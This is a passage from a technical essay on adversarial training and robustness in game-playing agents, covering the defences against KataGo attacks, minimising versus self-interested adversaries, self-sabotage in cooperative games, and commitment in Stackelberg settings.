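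Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start a small share of self-play games from positions that occur in cyclic attacks. The second was nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, the victim played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved victim. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through local patterns, with a vision transformer, in case the type of network caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

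| Defended program | New attack | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | induces KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | cyclic, by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | cyclic, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
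| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Attacks beat every defence, though some defences made attacking harder. The separately trained adversary in the table took less than 5% as much computing power as the victim, but it won only 4% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits. More search also helped KataGo against the attack that had won 65% of games. That attack won 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

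Across the nine rounds, the victim's training data included games from every earlier round. The final victim could beat all the earlier adversaries, so this averaging had prevented cycling and forgetting. But the victim could still lose to a ring of a different size, or one with different stones inside it. To a human these differences are minor, and the defence is much the same. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the victim learned to stop particular attacks without learning the general rule. They suspect self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never need to explore such positions.

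Training against many more attacks might work, because defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power. The obstacle is finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as the defence over the nine rounds. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that needs less computing power, MADRID, which doesn't train an adversary but searches for a varied set of situations in which a program plays badly. Tseng and colleagues also propose methods that train each new policy against a mixture of earlier ones, as fictitious play does.

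### Competitive games that are not zero-sum

The two adversaries can coincide even when the rewards do not sum to a constant. What matters is that the adversary can't gain by doing something that also helps the victim. A game is weakly unilaterally competitive if, whenever one player changes its policy and the other does not:

- a change that raises the player's own reward never raises the other's;
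- a change that leaves the player's own reward the same also leaves the other's the same.

Every zero-sum game meets this definition. So does a game in which the adversary receives twice what the victim loses, plus a fixed fee.

In these games every best response still minimises the victim's reward. Let b be a best response to π_v, and let k be any other adversary policy. Then U_a(π_v, b) ≥ U_a(π_v, k). If the inequality is strict, the first condition gives U_v(π_v, b) ≤ U_v(π_v, k). If the adversary's rewards are equal, the second condition makes the victim's rewards equal too. So U_v(π_v, b) ≤ U_v(π_v, k) in both cases, and since k could be any policy, b minimises the victim's reward.

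An adversary policy that minimises the victim's reward may not be a best response. If two policies reduce the victim's reward equally but one gives the adversary more reward, a minimising adversary might choose either, while a best-response adversary chooses the one that gives it more. The victim's reward is the same in both cases.

The three values therefore agree here as well. A committed victim faces its worst case, so its commitment value equals its security value. It also faces its worst case in equilibrium, so its Nash payoff cannot exceed the security value. The payoff cannot be lower either, because the victim could switch to a security policy. Leonardos and Melolidakis give a version of this proof.

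The victim's three values agree if the definition holds for the adversary's changes alone. For instance, the designer could add to the adversary's reward any amount that depends only on the victim's policy. The adversary's response doesn't affect that amount, so its best responses still minimise U_v.

Leonardos and Melolidakis also examine several other classes of games that resemble zero-sum games, and find that the three values can differ in some of them, including almost strictly competitive games. The definition of this class compares the original game with a second version in which both players ignore their own rewards and only try to minimise each other's. The original game is almost strictly competitive if some pair of policies is an equilibrium in both versions, and if the two versions have the same set of equilibrium payoffs, measured in the original rewards. The three values can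 differ even though these conditions might suggest that replacing self-interested players with minimising ones makes no difference.

The traveller's dilemma, which belongs to this class, shows that it can. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers are equal, both players receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Each player wants to name one less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. The security value is also 2. But if the victim commits to 100, the adversary's best response is 99, which earns it 101 and leaves the victim with 97. A minimising adversary would name 2 instead and leave the victim with 0. Both adversaries name 2 against the equilibrium victim, but they respond differently to almost every other victim.

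The values can also differ in strategically zero-sum games. A game is strategically zero-sum if some zero-sum game gives each player the same preferences between its own policies for every fixed co-policy. The two games then have the same best responses and equilibria. But best responses depend only on how each player's own choices affect its own reward, not on how much the adversary's choice reduces the victim's reward.

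### Matching pennies with a penalty

A small change to matching pennies makes all three values different. Each player chooses L or R, and the victim wins if the choices match. The change subtracts 3 from the victim's reward whenever the adversary plays R and leaves the adversary's reward the same. Each cell lists the victim's reward first.

| | Adversary plays L | Adversary plays R |
|---|---|---|
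| **Victim plays L** | 1, −1 | −4, 1 |
| **Victim plays R** | −1, 1 | −2, −1 |

The penalty does not change either player's best responses. The victim still does best by matching, because the penalty does not depend on its choice, and the adversary still does best by differing, because the penalty is not part of its reward. If the victim plays L with probability p, its expected reward is 2p − 1 when the adversary plays L and −2p − 2 when the adversary plays R.

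The victim's security value is −2. The adversary's action R is worse for the victim at every p, so a minimising adversary always plays it. The victim's reward is then −2p − 2, which is highest at p = 0, so the victim's security policy is always to play R.

The Nash equilibrium is the same as in ordinary matching pennies, with both players choosing each action half the time. The victim's expected payoff is −1.5, because the payoffs from matches and mismatches cancel and the victim incurs the penalty of 3 half the time.

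**The commitment value is 0.** A best-response adversary plays L if p is below 1/2 and R if p is above it. The victim can make L the adversary's only best response, and avoid the penalty, by playing L slightly less than half the time. Its payoff is −0.02 at p = 0.49 and approaches 0 as p approaches 1/2 from below.

The victim's policy now depends on how the designer trains it. Against a minimising adversary, it learns always to play R. A self-interested adversary would respond with L, leaving the victim with −1, which is better than its guarantee but worse than what it could get by committing. The equilibrium policy, p = 1/2, has a worst case of −3, so it is no longer a security policy. It is very close to the best policy to commit to, but at exactly 1/2 the adversary is indifferent between an action that gives the victim 0 and one that gives it −3. The ordinary victim update does not push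 the policy to the safer side, because it treats the adversary's policy as fixed and therefore the penalty as a constant.

In another example from Leonardos and Melolidakis, subtracting 8 from the victim's rewards in one column leaves the only Nash payoff at 3 but cuts the commitment value from 9⅓ to 3. They also report a result by Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir that, in a non-degenerate game, the Nash payoff is at least the security value and at most the commitment value. A game is non-degenerate if no mixed policy has more pure best responses than the number of actions it mixes. The commitment value is at least the Nash payoff because the victim can always commit to its equilibrium policy. If the adversary has several best responses to that policy, the victim can adjust it very slightly so that the adversary strictly prefers the one that is best for the victim. That response is at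 least as good for the victim as the mixture it faces in equilibrium.

### Classifiers trained on a substitute for errors

Image classification looks zero-sum, since an attacker alters a picture to cause a mistake and the classifier tries to avoid one. But a count of mistakes is hard to train on, because most small changes to the network don't change it. Designers therefore use a surrogate loss, a smoother quantity that is high when the classifier does badly. A common choice is cross-entropy, −ln(q), where q is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label.

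Standard adversarial training has the attacker maximise this loss and the classifier minimise it. That is a zero-sum game in the surrogate, but the attacker's best response may not cause any mistakes. Suppose there are three possible labels and the attacker can choose between two altered versions of a picture:

| | Correct label | Wrong label 1 | Wrong label 2 | Cross-entropy | Mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
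| **Version 1** | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.02 | no |
| **Version 2** | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.80 | yes |

An attacker that maximises cross-entropy picks version 1, which the classifier labels correctly, instead of the version it mislabels. This cannot happen with two labels, because the classifier makes a mistake whenever the probability on the correct label falls below 1/2, and the version with the highest loss is the one where that probability is lowest.

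The surrogate is a sound objective for the classifier. The classifier makes a mistake only if it gives the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, which means a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If it keeps its loss below that for every alteration, it makes no mistakes. The attacker has no such guarantee, because a high loss does not imply a mistake. Alexander Robey and colleagues make this argument in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023), and propose that the attacker should instead look for the alteration that gives some wrong label the largest lead over the correct one, while the classifier keeps minimising the surrogate. In the example, this attacker would choose version 2, where the wrong label leads by 0.10, over version 1, where it trails by 0.04.

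## Adversaries that minimise the victim's reward in general-sum games

Outside zero-sum games, the adversary may have to give up some of its own reward to lower the victim's. A minimising adversary does this however much reward it loses. Lauffer and colleagues call the result self-sabotage, meaning that the training objective leads a player to act irrationally, against its own incentive in the underlying game.

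Some actions that harm the victim are bad for the adversary only against the victim's current policy. In chicken, a minimising adversary drives on even if the victim does too, although this greatly lowers its own reward. But driving on is the best response to a victim that swerves, so a self-interested driver might well do it. Lauffer and colleagues report that during training the adversary always drives on and the victim learns to swerve, after which driving on is in the adversary's own interest too. In the running game, by contrast, column E is the adversary's worst action whatever the victim does.

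### When the victim has nothing to learn

Suppose the adversary in the running game plays C, D and E with probabilities c, d and e. A victim that plays A with probability p then expects

pc + (1 − p)d − e.

The slope of this reward in p is c − d, so the victim moves towards A when C is more likely than D, and towards B when D is more likely. Once the minimising adversary plays only E, c and d are both zero, so the slope is zero and every victim policy earns −1.

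The victim may learn something useful before that happens. If it leans towards A, it earns more against column C than against column D, so an adversary that started with equal probabilities drops C faster than D. The slope then turns towards B and pushes the victim back towards an even mixture. But the slope flattens as the adversary shifts to E, and the victim's policy stops changing, wherever it is by then. The designer cannot tell from a reward of −1 whether that final policy is good.

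This can also happen when the players' rewards differ. Lauffer and colleagues give a game with two ways to coordinate, one that gives the victim a reward of 3 and the adversary 2, and another that gives the victim 2 and the adversary 3. They add an adversary action that gives both players −1 whatever the victim does, and plain adversarial training leads the adversary to choose it.

A victim with no learning signal can also settle on a weakly dominated policy. Add a row W to the running game:

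| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **W** | 0 | 0 | −1 |

A weakly dominates W because it earns more against C and the same against D and E. But if the adversary plays E, a victim playing W cannot gain by switching, and the adversary cannot reduce the victim's reward further. Training can therefore stop at W and E. W is also a security policy, because every row has a worst case of −1 and no mixture of rows guarantees more.

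With a partner that pursues its own reward, W earns 0, while A earns 1 if the partner best-responds. Iterated elimination would have removed E first, because C is always better for the adversary, and then W, because tossing a coin between A and B earns 1/2 on average against both remaining columns. Occasional mistakes by the adversary would help only a little. If it played C and D with probability 0.01 each, A would do better than W in one episode out of a hundred and tie with it in the rest.

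An adversary can also sabotage itself while giving the victim plenty to learn. In another common-payoff game from Lauffer and colleagues, both players get 0.9 if the victim matches the adversary's C or D and 0 if it doesn't. If the adversary plays E, both get 1 whatever the victim does. The minimising adversary avoids E and keeps switching between C and D, and the victim follows. What the victim learns this way is useless with a self-interested partner, which would always play E.

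### A victim trained for the wrong opponent

In the next game, the victim learns a definite but wrong lesson. It chooses between a risky action that pays off only with the adversary's help and a safe action whose reward hardly depends on that help. The victim's reward is listed first.

| | Help | Punish |
|---|---|---|
| **Risky** | 10, 5 | −10, 0 |
| **Safe** | 1, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the victim plays Risky with probability r, its expected reward is 1 + 9r when the adversary helps and −10r when the adversary punishes. Punish is worse for the victim at every r, so a minimising adversary always punishes. The victim then does best by reducing r to zero, so training ends with Safe and Punish, and the victim gets 0.

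A self-interested adversary would choose Help, because it gets a reward of 5 from Help and 0 from Punish. The trained victim would then get 1, when it could have got 10 by playing Risky. The training curves would not show this problem, because the learning signal is strong throughout and the victim converges to the best possible policy against the adversary it trained with.

If the adversary helps with probability h, the victim's expected reward is 20h − 10 from Risky and h from Safe, so Risky is better when h exceeds 10/19 (about 53%) and Safe is better below that. A designer who expects the adversary to pursue its own interest, but allows a 1% chance that it malfunctions and punishes, should still prefer Risky, whose expected reward is 9.8, compared with 0.99 for Safe.

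### Why this victim still counts as rational

The victim that plays Safe is rational by Lauffer and colleagues' definition, because Safe is a best response to one possible co-policy, Punish. Every victim that learns a security policy is also rational in this sense if the players have finitely many actions and can mix them freely. This follows from Pearce's result, but a proof from the minimax theorem also identifies a co-policy that the victim's policy is a best response to.

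The proof applies the theorem to the victim's rewards alone. Hargreaves Heap and Seven point out that a player's security problem involves only its own payoffs. The problem is therefore a zero-sum game against an imaginary opponent that receives −U_v, even if the real game is general-sum. Let v be the victim's security value and π* the security policy it has learned.

1. By the minimax theorem, the adversary has a policy m against which no victim policy earns more than v.
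2. Since π* guarantees at least v against every adversary policy, it earns exactly v against m.
3. No other victim policy earns more than that against m, so π* is a best response to m.

In the Safe/Risky game, m is Punish. In the running game, m is E, so W passes the test. These victims respond correctly to a mistaken belief about the adversary. The adversary's rewards don't affect the choice of m, so the procedure would train the same victim if Punish gave the adversary 5 and Help gave it 0. Safe would then be the right policy, because it would get 0 and Risky would get -10.

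Rationalizability does use the adversary's rewards, and it rules out Safe. Elimination first removes Punish, leaving only Help. Against Help, Risky earns 10 and Safe earns 1, so Safe is eliminated too.

### Rewards the victim cannot influence

What pulls the security policy away from the victim's interests is the part of its reward that depends only on the adversary's action. Suppose the designer adds an amount h(b) to the victim's reward whenever the adversary plays b:

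U′_v(a, b) = U_v(a, b) + h(b).

For any fixed b, the victim gets the added h(b) whatever it does, so its best responses do not change. The same holds if the adversary mixes its actions, because the victim's choice does not affect the average of h. But adding h changes which of the adversary's actions is worst for the victim, and the victim's security policy depends on that. The penalty in the earlier version of matching pennies made the victim's security policy differ from its equilibrium policy in the same way.

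In the Safe/Risky game, adding an amount to both of the victim's rewards in the Punish column has the following effect:

| Added under Punish | Victim's security policy | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | 0 |
| 10.5 | Risky half the time | 5.5 |
| 20 | Risky | 10 |

In all three versions, Risky is the best response to Help and Safe is the best response to Punish. A self-interested adversary always helps, so the victim never receives the added amount, but that amount still moves the trained victim from one extreme to the other.

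Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove a general version of this. Suppose a policy s is a best response to some belief μ about the adversary, and the columns are adjusted so that s earns the same amount in each of them. Then s guarantees that amount. The adjustment leaves best responses unchanged, so any other policy earns no more than s on average against μ, and its reward in its worst column is therefore no higher than the amount s guarantees. This makes s a security policy. Together with the proof above, this shows that, with suitable column adjustments, a minimising adversary can train the victim to play exactly the policies that are not strictly dominated.

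In games with several steps, the victim can influence a reward term that depends on the adversary's action if it can influence the action itself. If the adversary reacts to the victim's earlier moves, the victim can act to avoid a penalty attached to the reaction, so its best responses change.

### Self-sabotage in trained agents

Lauffer and colleagues tested plain adversarial methods in STORM, a grid world in which two players collect green and red coins. When the players interact, the game draws one coin at random from each player's collection. Both players get 1 if the colours match and 0 if they don't. In these tests, neither player could see where the other was.

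They first attacked seven fixed victims, each trained by a different method, with adversaries that minimised the victim's reward. The adversaries learned to collect no coins, so there was never a match, and every victim scored 0.0. The attack was useless as a test of robustness because it gave the same score to a self-play victim that had earned 0.98 in training and to another victim that had earned nothing.

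The victim that had earned nothing was trained with plain adversarial training. It also scored 0.0 against adversaries that Lauffer and colleagues had constrained to play rationally, including an attack against which the self-play victim scored 0.96. So the adversary it was facing at the time does not fully explain its low score. A partner without coins makes every victim policy worth 0, just as column E makes every policy worth −1, and this victim had learned nothing it could use against other players.

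The same happened in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup, plate it and deliver it. In a kitchen called Cramped Room, a self-play victim earned 240 when paired with itself. According to the project page of Lauffer and colleagues, an adversary that minimised the victim's reward cut the score to zero by standing in front of the plate dispenser. No cook can serve soup without plates, so this result does not expose a weakness in the victim. The blocker that lay on the ground in the robot game You Shall Not Pass did expose one, because a runner that ignored it could win.

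Self-sabotage also affects methods that use an adversarial objective to find varied policies. Adversarial diversity trains several policies, usually one after another, to score well with themselves and badly with each other. The idea is that two policies that each succeed with themselves but fail together must have learned different strategies. In Cramped Room, policies trained this way scored 240 with themselves and 1.25 with each other. But Lauffer and colleagues found that the low score came from policies blocking the plate dispenser when they met an unfamiliar partner.

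CoMeDi, a method that Sarkar and colleagues designed to prevent such sabotage, did little better. It tries to keep policies from telling whether they are playing with their own partner or someone else's, so that they cannot save the sabotage for outsiders. Its policies scored 220 with themselves and 2 with each other, and they also blocked the dispenser. Lauffer and colleagues argue that hiding the partner's identity cannot solve the problem, because sabotage pays even in a game with nothing to observe:

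| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The pairs A–C and B–E each earn 1, but they earn 0 if they swap partners. If the first pair switches from C to D, it earns 0.9 instead of 1, and a player who picks B and meets D loses 1 instead of earning 0. The diversity objective favours this switch because it lowers the first pair's reward by only 0.1 and makes the two pairs much less compatible. But D is strictly worse than C whichever row the other player picks.

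Lauffer and colleagues also gave CoMeDi an easier way to do harm by changing STORM so that both players lost 0.1 for each step either spent in the top-left square. When paired with outsiders, CoMeDi's policies went to that square on purpose and incurred large losses. This is close to the column adjustments described above, since a player cannot avoid the penalty for the other's position.

### The case for security policies

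Von Neumann and Morgenstern defined the amount a player can secure on the assumption that the opponent may be "guided by the desire to inflict a loss rather than to achieve a gain". Ismail (2019), in *One for all, all for one*, objects that outside zero-sum games such an opponent may have to harm himself to inflict that loss. He proposes that players judge a possible agreement by its worst outcome among the cases where the other player keeps it or gains by breaking it. In the Safe/Risky game, an agreement to play Risky and Help is then worth 10 to the victim, because the adversary would lose 5 by switching to Punish.

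But a self-interested opponent can also make an equilibrium policy do badly, and at no cost to itself. Hargreaves Heap and Seven discuss an example that John Harsanyi published in 1964. With the victim as row player and its reward first, the game is:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| **x** | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **y** | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, the victim plays x with probability 4/5, the adversary plays x with probability 1/2, and the victim's expected payoff is 1.5. The victim's security policy plays x with probability 1/4 and earns an expected 1.5 whichever action the adversary plays. The security policy therefore guarantees the victim its equilibrium payoff, while the equilibrium policy earns only 0.4 if the adversary plays y.

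The adversary gets 1.6 from either column against the victim's equilibrium policy, so it loses nothing by choosing y. An opponent that chooses y may well exist, and the security policy protects the victim from it. Harsanyi called games of this kind unprofitable and argued that rational players should use their security policies in them.

Aumann and Maschler were more hesitant in *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (1972). According to *Maximin equilibrium* (Ismail, 2014), they did not know what to recommend in such games but thought security policies seemed preferable. In 1985, Aumann wrote more firmly that it was hard to see why players would use their equilibrium strategies. The victim could still get more than 1.5. If it could commit to playing x slightly less than 4/5 of the time, and the adversary saw this and best-responded, the adversary would choose x and the victim would get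 almost 2.6.

Ismail (2014) shows how easily the argument for security policies fails. He starts from an unprofitable game in which the players can guarantee themselves their equilibrium payoffs of 3 and 4. He then gives both an extra action, "trick", that always gives its user 0. A player who uses one of the original actions against trick loses a small amount. The original equilibrium remains an equilibrium, because neither player would give up 3 or 4 to get 0. But the old security policies now risk a small loss, so the new security policy for both players is trick, which guarantees 0. Unlike column E, trick is the best response to an opponent who also plays it, so requiring each player's action to be a best response to something would not remove it.

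Eilon (1973), in *Further thoughts on the minimax principle*, accepts that players can often do better than their security policies in a game that is not zero-sum, but says that they need restraint and cooperation to do so. The next game is one of those in which Hargreaves Heap and Seven find that two security players earn more than two equilibrium players. It is symmetric, and the row player's rewards are:

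| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| **y** | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| **z** | 8 | 4 | 3 |

In the only equilibrium, each player plays x with probability 1/2 and y and z with probability 1/4 each, and earns 5.75. The security policy plays y with probability 5/8 and z with probability 3/8. It guarantees 5.5, while the equilibrium policy guarantees only 2.5. If both players use the security policy, each earns 6.125. If one uses the security policy and the other uses the equilibrium policy, the first earns 5.75 and the second earns 5.625.

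The security policy also does well against an adversary that best-responds to it. The adversary plays y and earns 7.625, and the security player gets 6.5, more than in equilibrium. A victim trained against a minimising adversary would therefore do well in this game, even though its training opponent was far more hostile than any it is likely to meet.

However, this result depends on the same parts of the reward that mislead the victim in the Safe/Risky game. Hargreaves Heap and Seven multiply the payoffs by 4 and then add amounts that depend only on the other player's action. The best responses and the equilibrium stay the same, but equilibrium players now earn 29 each and security players earn 28. In any finite two-player game, other additions of this kind can make security policies do at least as well as any chosen equilibrium.

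Hargreaves Heap and Seven compared equilibrium and security policies across all symmetric games with three actions per player and strictly ranked outcomes. They considered only pure policies and found that on balance neither kind was superior. They also show that when each player has at least two actions, both players can do better in equilibrium than with security policies, and this advantage can survive small changes to the rewards. In the Safe/Risky game, only the victim does better in equilibrium. The adversary's security policy is Help, so if both players use security policies, they play Safe and Help. The victim then gets 1, compared with 10 in equilibrium, while the adversary gets 5 in both cases.

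## Adversaries that maximise their own reward in general-sum games

A best-response adversary avoids the worst failures of a minimising one. In the Safe/Risky game it always helps, so the victim learns Risky and gets 10. In the running game it never plays column E. But an adversary that pursues its own interest has no particular reason to look for the victim's weaknesses, and if the two players' interests coincide, it has a reason to avoid them.

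### How a helpful adversary leaves the victim brittle

Suppose the victim in the running game starts by playing A with probability 0.6. The adversary then gets 0.6 on average from column C and 0.4 from column D, so it plays C. Against C, the victim's reward rises with the probability of A, so it learns always to play A, and both players get 1. The victim never faces D in training, and playing A against D would give it 0. If a second training run starts with the victim playing A with probability 0.4, it ends with the victim playing B and the adversary playing D. When the victim from one run plays against the adversary from the other, both get 0.

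Both victims are rational. A is undominated and rationalizable, and it forms a Nash equilibrium with C. The victim is just unprepared for an equally rational partner that chose the other way of coordinating.

Anticipating the adversary's response makes this worse. If the victim plays A with probability p and the adversary best-responds, the victim gets max(p, 1 − p), which is lowest at p = 1/2. Anticipation therefore leads the victim away from the even mixture, although that mixture is the only policy that guarantees an expected reward of 1/2 against both C and D. In matching pennies, by contrast, anticipation leads the victim to the mixture with the best guarantee.

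Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explained the difference with two small game trees. In the zero-sum tree, an agent chooses a branch where it expects a human opponent to limit its reward to 3, and it gets 7 if the human makes a mistake. In the common-payoff tree, the agent chooses a branch that is worth 8 to both players if the human then makes the best move, but both get 1, the lowest reward in the tree, if the human makes a mistake. An opponent's mistakes can therefore only help an agent that expects optimal play, while a partner's mistakes can greatly reduce its reward.

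They tested this in a simplified version of Overcooked, with a shared reward of 20 for each soup. They recorded people playing together in five kitchens, split the recordings in two, and trained a model on each half to imitate human play. One model was available for training agents, and the other stood in for a human partner in the tests.

Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves, but with the stand-in human they struggled to match even the imitation model. The stand-in's clumsiness explains only part of the drop, because an agent trained with the stand-in did much better with it. Agents trained with a population of other agents failed in the same way as the self-play agents. Training with the imitation model helped considerably, although that model was crude enough to get stuck walking into its partner. In tests with real people, Carroll and colleagues found a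 weaker version of the same pattern.

Most of the evidence on this problem comes from self-play, in which the partner is a copy of the victim, not a separately trained adversary. In a common-payoff game, both kinds of partner have an incentive to make the victim's current behaviour succeed. Lauffer and colleagues make this point about self-play in cooperative games, where exploiting a partner's weakness would lower the shared reward.

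They also measured how large the hidden weaknesses can be. In Cramped Room, a self-play victim earned 240 with itself but 4.6 with an adversary that had to be a best response to some partner. The victim had learned to move around its partner clockwise, and the adversary moved anticlockwise, so they blocked each other. Unlike standing in front of the plate dispenser, moving anticlockwise is a sensible way to cook with a partner that does the same, so the low score reveals a weakness the victim could learn to overcome.

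### Later evidence of brittleness

The problem persists in more recent work. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which four agents start in the middle of a small grid and must each reach a different one of four goals. There are 24 ways to assign the goals, all equally good if everyone follows the same one. Self-play agents earned 990.0 with copies of themselves and 77.4 with agents from other training runs of the same method.

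Several methods that vary the training partners did little better. The best of them, which trains with saved versions of agents from many runs, earned 236.3 with unfamiliar partners. Kang and colleagues raised this to 957.2 by penalising the training partners for entering particular states, which forced them to find different routes to the goals. The final agent then had to coordinate with all of these partners. Kang and colleagues tuned their method's settings separately for each environment, so their figure may be somewhat inflated, but the gap is large.

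A brittle cook may also fail to do a job that its usual partner always did. *PopGen* (2026) gives task counts for Overcooked agents paired with partners that do only part of the work. With a partner that filled the pot and started it, a self-play cook served an average of 5.55 soups per episode. With a partner that plated and served but never fetched onions, it put no onions in the pot, so there was no soup to serve. When the partner filled the pot without starting it, the cook picked up a dish about 22 times per episode but never started the pot. A cook trained with a more varied population put about five onions in the pot per episode when its partner fetched none.

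Varying the environment is another possible remedy, since an agent trained in many kitchens cannot memorise a routine for one of them. Jha and colleagues found earlier that this alone could improve coordination with people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues found limits to it in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), using a foraging task in which two agents must both go to the same one of two goals. An agent trained by self-play with many goal positions coped with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, it earned about half as much as an agent that had also trained with a population of partners.

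Zhang and colleagues also studied a population of self-play cooks in one Overcooked situation. When holding an onion just below a pot, some cooks preferred to move up and use that pot, while others preferred to move left, even though they had trained in many kitchens. In tests with 73 people in two kitchens, the agent trained with varied partners as well as varied kitchens earned more than any of the alternatives.

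### Committing to a dominated policy

The victims described so far are rational with the partner they trained with. A victim trained to anticipate the adversary's response can be irrational even with that partner. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) works through the next game, a standard example from the literature on commitment. The victim's reward is listed first.

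| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

U earns the victim 1 more than D in both columns, so it strictly dominates D. An adversary that expects U prefers L, so the only equilibrium is (U, L), which gives each player 1. The ordinary victim update leads to this equilibrium because moving towards U raises the victim's reward whatever the adversary does. Training against a minimising adversary leads to the same equilibrium, since that adversary plays L, which is always worse for the victim than R.

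Now suppose the victim fixes its policy first and the adversary sees it. If the victim commits to D, the adversary plays R and the victim gets 2. The victim can get more by mixing. If it plays U with probability 0.49, the adversary earns 0.49 from L and 0.51 from R, so it plays R, and the victim gets 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the probability of U rises towards 1/2, the victim's reward approaches 2.5. The adversary gets about 0.5, half of what it gets in equilibrium.

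No co-policy makes this mixture a best response. If the adversary plays R with probability r, U earns the victim 1 + 2r and D earns it 2r. Mixing U and D equally earns 0.5 + 2r, which is 0.5 less than U earns for every r. The policy that earns the victim the most after the adversary responds is therefore strictly dominated, so it fails even the weakest standard of rationality.

A designer can produce such a victim unintentionally. Suppose the designer trains several versions of the victim, lets an adversary adapt fully to each, and keeps the version with the highest final score. A version that plays U with probability 0.49 scores 2.49, and a version that always plays U scores 1. The selection therefore favours the dominated policy, even though no part of the procedure refers to commitment.

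### Where the incentive to commit comes from

The slope of the victim's reward after the adversary responds is, as before, a direct slope plus a response term:

dF/dπ_v = ∂U_v/∂π_v + (∂U_v/∂π_a) · (dr/dπ_v).

In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) base a learning rule on this total slope. The leader learns more slowly than the follower so that the follower stays close to its best response.

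To find how the response changes, treat each policy as a single adjustable number. If the adversary's best response is smooth and not at the edge of its range, a small change in π_a has no first-order effect on its own reward:

∂U_a/∂π_a = 0 at π_a = r(π_v).

This must remain true as the victim's policy changes. Differentiating it with respect to π_v gives

dr/dπ_v = −(∂²U_a/∂π_v∂π_a) / (∂²U_a/∂π_a²).

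The denominator is negative because the adversary's reward is at a maximum, so the adversary raises π_a if the victim's change makes doing so more profitable, and lowers it otherwise. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) uses the same formula, with network weights in place of single numbers, to train a policy that accounts for its adversary's response.

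In a zero-sum game, ∂U_v/∂π_a = −∂U_a/∂π_a, which is zero at the adversary's best response. The second term of the victim's total slope is therefore zero, however strongly the adversary reacts. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) notes that if the victim's direct slope is also zero, its total slope is zero. So a victim that anticipates the adversary's response has no first-order reason to move away from an equilibrium.

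The second term also disappears in a common-payoff game, because there ∂U_v/∂π_a = ∂U_a/∂π_a, which is again zero. The adversary is already doing what is best for the victim, so the victim gains nothing by manipulating it. Brittleness in such games comes instead from the victim meeting only one way of cooperating.

Between these extremes, the policy that maximises the adversary's own reward is generally neither the best nor the worst one for the victim. A small shift in that policy then changes U_v, and the victim can gain by provoking a shift that raises it. The victim has no such incentive if the adversary does not react at all, as in the Safe/Risky game, where the adversary helps no matter what the victim does.

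### The terms in a duopoly

Cournot's model of two competing firms has smooth responses, so we can calculate both terms. Let the victim and the adversary each choose a quantity to produce, q₁ and q₂. Production costs nothing, and both sell at a price of 12 − q₁ − q₂. The victim's profit is

U_v = q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂),

and the adversary's is the same with q₂ in front. The adversary's best response is r(q₁) = 6 − q₁/2, so it cuts its output by half a unit for each unit the victim adds. When both firms best-respond to each other, each produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

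If the victim commits first, its profit after the adversary responds is

F(q₁) = q₁(12 − q₁ − 6 + q₁/2) = 6q₁ − q₁²/2.

This is highest at q₁ = 6. The adversary then produces 3, the price is 3, the victim earns 18 and the adversary earns 9. The table shows the two terms at each point.

| | Direct slope, 12 − 2q₁ − q₂ | Response term, (−q₁) · (−1/2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium: 4 and 4** | 0 | +2 | +2 |
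| **Commitment: 6 and 3** | −3 | +3 | 0 |

At the equilibrium, the ordinary update leaves the victim's output unchanged, but a victim that anticipates the adversary's response raises its output because the adversary will then produce less. At the commitment point, the direct slope is −3, so the victim would gain by cutting its output if the adversary's stayed at 3. Its best response to 3 is 4.5, which would earn 20.25 instead of 18. But an adversary that could respond to that cut would produce more.

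Producing 6 is a best response to an adversary that produces nothing, so a victim that produces 6 is rational by Lauffer and colleagues' definition. But producing 6 isn't rationalizable. Quantities above 6 are never best responses, so the first round of elimination removes them. If neither firm produces more than 6, no best response is below 3, so the second round removes quantities below 3. If neither firm produces less than 3, no best response is above 4.5, so the third round removes 6. Continuing the process leaves only 4.

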